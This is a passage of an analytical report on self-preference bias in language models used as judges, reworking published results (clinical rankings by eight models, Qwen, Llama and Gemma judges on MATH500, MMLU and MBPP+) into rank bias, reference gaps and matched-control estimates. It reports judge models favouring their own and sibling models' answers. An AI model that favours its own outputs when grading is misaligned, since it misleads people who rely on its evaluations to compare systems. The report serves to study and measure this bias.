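Ansari and colleagues prefer rank bias because it compares verdicts on the same answer and doesn't depend on how a judge uses the scoring scale. Both are real advantages. It is also a measure that earlier sections have already examined, in different units. An answer's rank is one plus the number of competitors placed above it, so with seven competitors

rank bias = 7 × (self-win rate − other judges' win rate for the same answers).

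The figure in places is seven times the reference gap when the other seven judges are the reference. I derived this relation myself, leaving out the study's small correction for presentation order. Sol's +2.94 places correspond to a gap of 42 percentage points, Opus's +0.97 to 14, and the average of +1.22 to 17.

Rank bias therefore has the same weakness as the reference gap when judges are careless. A judge that ranked at random would place every answer 4.5th on average. Its rank bias would be about −2.5 if its own answers were Opus's, and about +2.5 if they were Qwen 3.8 27B's (own calculations).

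This weakens the evidence against the two Qwen judges. If a judge errs at the same rate *e* whether or not its own answer is better, and *p* is the base rate, the gap is *e*(1 − 2*p*). If the other judges' verdicts are correct, an error rate of about 17% would produce all of Qwen 3.5 122B's rank bias, and about 6% would produce all of Qwen 3.8 27B's (own calculations). Such error rates would not be unusual for a model judge. For the other six judges, random errors would add at most three points to the gap or reduce it, so they can't explain Sol's 42-point gap.

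### How far could each judge move its own answer?

An answer can't rank higher than first. The other judges ranked Opus's answers 2.01 on average, so Opus could gain at most 1.01 places by favouring itself, and it gained 0.97. Sol's answers averaged 4.67, so its rank bias could have been as high as 3.67. The next table shows each judge's rank bias as a share of the most it could have gained (own calculations from the published win rates and rank biases).

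| Judge | Mean rank from other judges | Largest possible gain | Actual gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.66 | 2.66 | 2.22 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.67 | 3.67 | 2.94 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.08 | 3.08 | 1.24 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.46 | 3.46 | 0.65 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.70 | 3.70 | 0.68 | 18% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.62 | 5.62 | 0.73 | 13% |
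| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.00 | 6.00 | 0.32 | 5% |

Opus moves from fourth to first. The other judges placed a competitor above Opus in 14.5% of comparisons, while Opus placed one above itself in 0.6%. If we assume that all of a judge's comparisons are equally uneven, solving the sigmoid formula from the reference-gap derivation for the bonus also puts Opus first, at about 3.3 against 2.2 for each GPT judge (own calculation). The same ceiling on win rates kept QwQ-32B's gap small when its answers won over 90% of the time.

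The new order isn't necessarily right. If Opus's answers really were the best on almost every question, an accurate judge would rank them first almost every time, as Opus did, and the 2.01 would reflect mistakes by the other judges. A judge could reach a 96% share either by favoring its own answers or by being right nearly every time.

Some of those mistakes may have been self-preference by the other judges. Terra gave its own answers an average rank of 1.44. Any answer it didn't rank first was ranked second or lower, so it must have put itself first on at least 56% of the questions (own calculation). On those questions, Terra could not have ranked Opus higher than second.

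### When every judge pushes the others down

The same displacement inflates the average rank bias. Eight ranks always add up to 36, so a judge that lifts its own answer by *b* places must push the other seven down by *b* places in total, or *b*/7 each on average. If all eight judges do this, each answer gains *b* places from its author and loses *b*/7 from everyone else:

rank bias = *b* + *b*/7 = 8*b*/7.

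The published 1.22 places therefore correspond to an actual lift of about 1.07 places (own calculation). *Who Judges Matters* derives the same kind of correction for its four model families, where the factor is 4/3. Dividing its average family effect of 6.7 points by that factor would give a lift of 5.0 points.

The correction applies only to the average. A judge that moves its own answer from fifth to second pushes down the three answers it passes and leaves the rest where they were. Answers near the top are the most likely to be pushed down. This is another reason to be careful about the result for Opus.

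A similar calculation separates preference for a judge's own answers from preference for those of its sibling, the other model from the same developer. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places closer to first than judges from other families did. They caution that this figure can't distinguish the two preferences, because it includes each judge's verdict on its own answer. Combined with the 1.22, however, it can. Let *x* be how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and *y* the same for its sibling's answer. The family figure gives

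(*x* + *y*)/2 = 1.27.

One of the seven "other judges" in the rank bias is the sibling, so

*x* − *y*/7 = 1.22.

The solution is *x* = 1.39 and *y* = 1.16 (own calculation, assuming both published averages weight every model equally). On average, a judge favoured its sibling's answers nearly as much as its own. This suggests that the judges were mostly responding to something models from the same developer share, such as style or criteria for a good clinical answer. The four families may differ from this average.

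### Without criteria, with names, and in longer conversations

Judges might favour their own answers because those answers happen to fit the five criteria. To check this, Ansari and colleagues had the judges rank the same answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. The average rank bias was +1.26, almost the same as with the criteria. Qwen 3.8 27B, at +0.16, was the only judge without a clear preference for its own answers. The rankings made with and without the criteria agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time.

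In another run, on 200 questions, every answer was labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. The average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. After correction for testing eight judges, only Opus's decrease was statistically significant. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, by contrast, labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score. Their label was "your own selection", whereas these labels were model names, and a judge may not identify which name is its own.

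The study also included simulated consultations, in which each of the eight models played the clinician in 200 scenarios and a separate model played the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average rank bias was between +0.53 and +0.62, about half as large as for single answers, and showed no clear trend as the conversations got longer. Sol's rank bias fell the most, from +2.94 for single answers to an average of +0.89. A judge's rank bias on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its rank bias on another, even within medicine.

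The self-win rate also closely follows quality in the conversations. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first overall after two turns and last after eight. Its self-win rate dropped from 72.6% to 29.9%, while its rank bias fell only from +0.62 to +0.41. Opus's self-win rate rose from 51.6% to 88.4% over the same span, although Opus scored its own conversations lower than the other judges did at every length.

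### Could the other judges be wrong?

All of these calculations use the other seven judges as the standard. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their blinded review by physicians, so their results show that a judge disagrees with the panel but not whether the judge or the panel is right.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare pairs of other answers to the same 620 questions. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence's own tool, and each physician judged answers in their own specialty. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs. Physicians who saw only the text of the answers, without citations, rated GPT-5.5 lowest on all five criteria, but GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility.

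Feng and colleagues use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to report how closely the judges' rankings matched the physicians'. Tau can be converted into the number of pairs ranked in the same order. Four systems form six pairs, so the five criteria give 30 pairs. Assuming no ties, Gemini agreed with the physicians on 22 of the 30, Claude on 19 and GPT-5.5 on 12. The three judges combined agreed on 14, one fewer than expected by chance (own calculations from the published correlations).

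That comparison is harsher on the judges than it looks, because some of the pairs were practically tied. On accuracy, for example, the physicians put Claude and Gemini within a percentage point of each other. The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence's system was best. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the study's authors work for it. Most of the models in the later study are newer. The result shows that a panel of leading models can rank clinical answers quite differently from physicians, but it doesn't show that the panel of eight was wrong about Opus or Sol.

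Adding judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On a measure that gives equal weight to each type of verdict, the majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9%, slightly below the 49.4% of the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one of Kohli's tests, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time, while the panel of nine was right 77.7% of the time.

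Mikhailov and colleagues use a stricter test of self-preference than is possible with a panel alone. They check whether a judge favours answers from its own model family more than both human annotators and control judges do. Including control judges helps avoid mistaking a general difference between models and people for favouritism. Nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed self-preference, especially on overall quality and naturalness.

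### Other reversals from unchanged verdicts

In the medical test by Pombal and colleagues, Qwen3-235B wrongly passed its own answers 1.12 times as often as those of unrelated models, a clear sign of self-preference. When they compared it only with unrelated models of similar quality, the ratio fell to 0.95. The same change raised Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio from 0.90 to 1.13. Both calculations used the same verdicts and differed only in the comparison group.

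How a study counts inconsistent verdicts can matter as much. In *Who Judges Matters*, the judges reversed their choice on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Counting each reversal as a tie gives the average family effect of 6.7 points. Dropping the reversals raises it to 21.1. The paper doesn't treat the larger figure as a correction, because dropping pairs also changes how much each judge contributes. Qwen reversed its choice on 42.1% of pairs and Gemma on 78.8%, so Qwen counts for much more in the larger figure.

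### Four imaginary judges

Invented judges make it easier to see what each metric responds to, because we know how the judges decide. The first always picks the better answer, the second picks at random, and the third always picks its own answer. The fourth is fair but noisy, picking the worse answer 20% of the time regardless of who wrote it.

Each judge appears twice, at base rates of 20% and 88%. At 20%, its own answers are usually worse than the ones they are compared with, as the other judges found for Qwen 3.5 122B. At 88%, they are usually better, as GPT-4's were in Chatbot Arena. All figures are this report's own calculations, which assume that the reference is always right and that there are no ties.

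| Judge | Base rate | Self-win rate | Reference gap (points) | Equal-opportunity bias | Unjustified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Perfect | 88% | 88% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 20% | 50% | +30 | 0 | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 88% | 50% | −38 | 0 | 50% |
| Always picks itself | 20% | 100% | +80 | 1 | 100% |
| Always picks itself | 88% | 100% | +12 | 1 | 100% |
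| Fair but noisy | 20% | 32% | +12 | 0 | 20% |
| Fair but noisy | 88% | 72.8% | −15.2 | 0 | 20% |

At a base rate of 20%, the fair but noisy judge's own answer is better in 20 of 100 comparisons, and the judge picks it in 16 of those. The other answer is better in the remaining 80, and the judge wrongly picks its own in 16 of those. It therefore picks itself 32 times, 12 more than it should. Its justified rate is 16/20, or 80%, and its unjustified rate is 16/80, or 20%, so its equal-opportunity bias is 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.

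The reference gap is +12 points both for this judge, which has no favouritism, and for the one that always picks itself against weak opponents. The self-win rate is no better, since it is 88% for the perfect judge with good answers and 50% for the coin-flipping judge, though neither favours itself. Equal-opportunity bias singles out the judge that always picks itself, but it can't distinguish a perfect judge from a coin-flipping one. The unjustified rate can, but it is 50% for the coin-flipping judge even though that judge has no favouritism.

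In this table, you can identify all four judges at either base rate from the last two columns together. This is partly because the noisy judge errs equally often whether its own answer is better or worse. A real judge may err more often in one case than in the other, even if it is fair.

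## Do stronger models favour themselves more?

Published studies give conflicting answers, mainly because they use different metrics. The table shows four of these studies. Model sizes such as 14B are in billions of parameters.

| Metric | Trend as models get stronger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reference gap | Falls | 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, 2.1 for the 14B version |
| Self-win rate | Rises | Correlation with task accuracy of 0.801 on MATH500, 0.817 on MMLU and 0.771 on MBPP+ |
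| Unjustified rate | Rises, least clearly in programming | 57.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 |
| Preference between equally good answers | No clear trend | 20 models, most of them from 2025 |

The first row comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues, the next two from Chen and colleagues and the last from Yang and colleagues.

The self-win rate is the weakest evidence, because it rises with the quality of a judge's own answers even if the judge is perfect. Its correlation of about 0.8 with task accuracy could therefore arise without any bias.

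Ties probably strengthen the correlation by lowering weak judges' self-win rates, such as Qwen2.5-3B's 1.7% in mathematics. Those rates would probably have been much higher if the judges had been forced to choose. Verdicts that reverse when the answers are swapped count as ties here, but they should be a smaller problem with current judges, since *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language models it tested.

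### Why the smallest judges have the largest gaps

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared each Qwen2.5 model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is far stronger than the smallest Qwens. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time, so its gap would be 41.7 points if the panel preferred those answers 8.3% of the time (own calculation). That rate is plausible for a model with half a billion parameters.

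Roytburg and colleagues applied their matched control to the same AlpacaEval comparisons, so three metrics are available for the same judges.

| Judge | Reference gap (points) | Average probability for its own losing answers | Difference from other models' losing answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +41.7 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +2.1 | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +2.6 | 22.3% | +11.9 |

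The reference gap and the unjustified rate are both much lower for the larger models, but the controlled difference is higher. The smallest model was close to guessing, as shown earlier. The 32B model gave other models' losing answers only 10.4% and its own 22.3%, so it judged much more accurately but also favoured its own answers more. The sizes in between roughly fit this pattern, with controlled differences of −0.4 points for 1.5B, −2.3 for 3B and +3.3 for 7B against the same opponent.

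Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have smaller gaps because they follow instructions and judge quality better. That is probably right, but it explains why they make fewer errors, not why they would favour themselves less. Their comparison of Llama-3.1-8B (a gap of 21.6 points) with Llama-3.1-70B (0.4 points) also doesn't separate errors from self-preference. Given the panel's win rate for the 8B model's answers, a judge choosing at random would have had a gap of about 22 points (own calculation).

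Roytburg and colleagues list between 873 and 1,476 AlpacaEval cases for Qwen judges that faced a single opponent, but the data set has only 500 questions. Some questions must have been counted more than once, which makes the results look more certain in the significance tests than they are.

### Fewer wrong answers, but a higher rate

Suppose a weak model judges its own answers against another model's on 100 questions, and its answer is worse on 40. It picks its own answer on 20 of those 40, so its rate of unjustified wins is 50%. A stronger model's answer is worse on only 10 questions, and it picks its own on 8 of them. Its rate is higher, at 80%, but it has only 8 unjustified wins compared with the weak model's 20.

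The Qwen2.5 judges show similar results on MMLU. The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations. The first is the number of cases multiplied by the average probability for the judge's own wrong answers, and the second is the number of cases multiplied by the difference that remains after the matched control.

| Judge | Cases where only the opponent was right | Probability for its own wrong answer | Controlled difference (points) | Expected unjustified wins | Part left after the control |
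|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 173 | 53.9% | +2.8 | 93 | 5 |
| 7B | 111 | 52.8% | +10.3 | 59 | 11 |
| 14B | 70 | 60.0% | +12.9 | 42 | 9 |
| 32B | 66 | 67.6% | +17.1 | 45 | 11 |
| 72B | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 | 31 | 10 |

Unjustified wins fall by two thirds from the smallest judge to the largest, but the whole decline is in errors that the judge would also have made about other models' answers. When the control removes those errors, the part that remains doubles from 3B to 7B and then stays about the same.

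Chen and colleagues recommend larger judges partly because they write fewer wrong answers and so have fewer chances to favour a wrong answer of their own. This advantage holds only while the opponents stay the same. If both models in the invented example met opponents as good as themselves, each would have the worse answer on 50 of 100 questions. At the same rates of self-preference as before, the weak model would get 25 unjustified wins and the strong one 40 (own calculation). On a leaderboard where the leading models are close together, the rate at which a judge favours its own worse answers matters more than the number of times it did so against weak opponents.

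One likely reason stronger models pick their own wrong answers more often is that they get the easy questions right, so the mistakes they still make tend to be convincing and hard to notice when checking. Mistakes in the answer key could have a similar effect, because a judge that sticks to a correct answer the key marks wrong appears to favour its own error. If the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, those could account for up to 5% of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 400, but up to 20% for a model marked wrong on 100 (own calculation).

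The trend also varies by model family. On MATH500, Qwen's unjustified rate rises steeply with size, but Llama's barely changes, from 32.7% for the 3B model to 34.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. On MMLU, Llama's rises from 30.1% to 73.4%, while Gemma's is about 47% at both sizes. Because the eleven judges come from three families, a correlation across them can reflect differences between families as well as in ability.

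In programming, even the direction of the trend is uncertain. Chen and colleagues, who count the judge's picks, report a rise from 46.6% for Qwen2.5-3B to 62.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Roytburg and colleagues, who average probabilities in their reproduction, report a fall from 50.1% to 25.8%. This difference in method can't explain all of the disagreement. When Qwen2.5-32B judged its own programs against Llama-3.2-1B's, it picked its own wrong program 66.7% of the time in the original study, but gave those programs an average probability of 0.0% in the reproduction. The two studies must have used different verdicts.

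### What survives the matched control

Larger judges have larger controlled differences in all three families. These are simple averages over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, in percentage points (own calculations).

| Family | Smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | +0.3 (3B), +8.8 (7B), +5.7 (14B), +10.0 (32B), +16.5 (72B) |
| Llama 3 | −6.0 (3.2-3B), −1.1 (3.1-8B), +3.9 (3.1-70B), +9.5 (3.3-70B) |
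| Gemma 2 | −2.5 (9B), +3.6 (27B) |

Qwen2.5-72B is the only judge with a statistically significant positive difference on all three tests. The 7B, 14B and 32B versions each have a significant positive difference on two. Llama-3.3-70B has a large difference on MMLU (+23.3) but a slightly negative one on MATH500 (−3.8), so its average doesn't show how much the result varies between tests.

Some of this trend may come from the control. The stand-ins come from a shared pool of models, so the largest judges are mostly compared with weaker models and the smallest with stronger ones. If weaker models' wrong answers are easier to reject, large judges will seem to favour themselves and small judges will seem to mark themselves down, which is the pattern in the table.

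The earlier check supports this concern. When only the two models closest to each judge in accuracy were used, the differences for Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-32B shrank but did not disappear. The larger Qwen models probably favour their own answers, but by less than the main results suggest. The rise in the Gemma family is weak evidence, because Gemma-2-27B's result depends on the choice of stand-ins.

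### Bias between equally good answers

Yang and colleagues plotted bias against the average quality of each model's answers and found no clear linear relationship, but they don't give a correlation coefficient. Their second measure of capability, how often a judge recognises a much better answer, has a correlation of 0.17 with bias, with a 95% interval from about −0.29 to +0.57 (own calculation from the published figures). This correlation doesn't support the claim in their introduction that stronger capabilities often go with larger bias, but it is consistent with their narrower conclusion that a capable judge may still be biased. LongCat-Flash-Chat recognised the better answer most often, 87% of the time, and also had the strongest self-preference.

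This is a rough measure of capability. Each judge was tested on only 100 pairs, so a score of 84% has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and the 13 judges that scored between 81% and 87% can't be reliably ranked. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both strong reasoning models, scored 55% and 51%, about what guessing would give. They can probably recognise a much better answer, so the instruction to reply with a single letter may have caused their low scores.

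In the Llama family, measured bias also changes with size, from −0.1 points at 3B to −6.0 at 8B and −15.1 at 70B, but this pattern depends on the metric. The 3B model's baseline was 0.7%, which implies that it gave the same verdict in both orders on only about 1.4% of pairs, so its measured bias could hardly have been far from zero. Among consistent verdicts, the 8B model picked its own answer about 13% of the time and the 70B model 22% (own calculations, assuming equal consistency on both kinds of pair), so by that measure the 8B model marked itself down more.

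DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both have 671 billion parameters, but the first had a bias of +2.4 points and the second +22.6. Differences in training are a more likely explanation than capability alone, although the study didn't test this.

### Results from 2026

Studies published in 2026 don't settle the question either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found relatively strong self-preference in both Gemma-3-4B, a small model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large one. GPT-4o showed relatively little.

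In the programming test by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 was the most accurate of twelve judges (97%) and had by far the highest self-preference ratio (20.15). Accuracy and the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.57 across the twelve judges, but −0.22 on medical answers (own calculations). Larger models did not have higher ratios in the two families compared by size. In programming, the ratio was 2.21 for Qwen3-4B and 0.83 for Qwen3-235B, and 1.54 for Gemma-3-4B and 1.03 for Gemma-3-27B.

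The ratio tends to make accurate judges look more biased, because it divides by how often a judge passes other models' failures. A judge that passes 60% of them can't have a ratio above 1.67, even if it passes all of its own, while a judge that passes only 1% reaches a ratio of 20 by passing 20% of its own (own calculation). GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot, since it presumably fails mainly on difficult problems. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and judge quality, but a ratio of 20 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is twenty times as biased as a judge with a ratio of 1.

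The clinical study by Ansari and colleagues includes a more capable and a mid-tier model from each of four developers. The more capable model had the larger rank bias at OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, but at Google the mid-tier model did. The average bias was +1.33 places for the more capable models and +1.11 for the mid-tier models (own calculation), a small difference given that there are only four pairs.

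Whether judges with better answers favour themselves more again depends on the metric. Rank bias has a correlation of only 0.33 with how highly the other judges ranked a model's answers, which is too weak to mean much with eight judges. When rank bias is expressed as a share of the most each judge could have gained, its rank correlation with answer quality is 0.93 (own calculations). Part of this correlation is built in because, as with Claude Opus 5 earlier, a judge with the best answers can reach a high share just by ranking them correctly.
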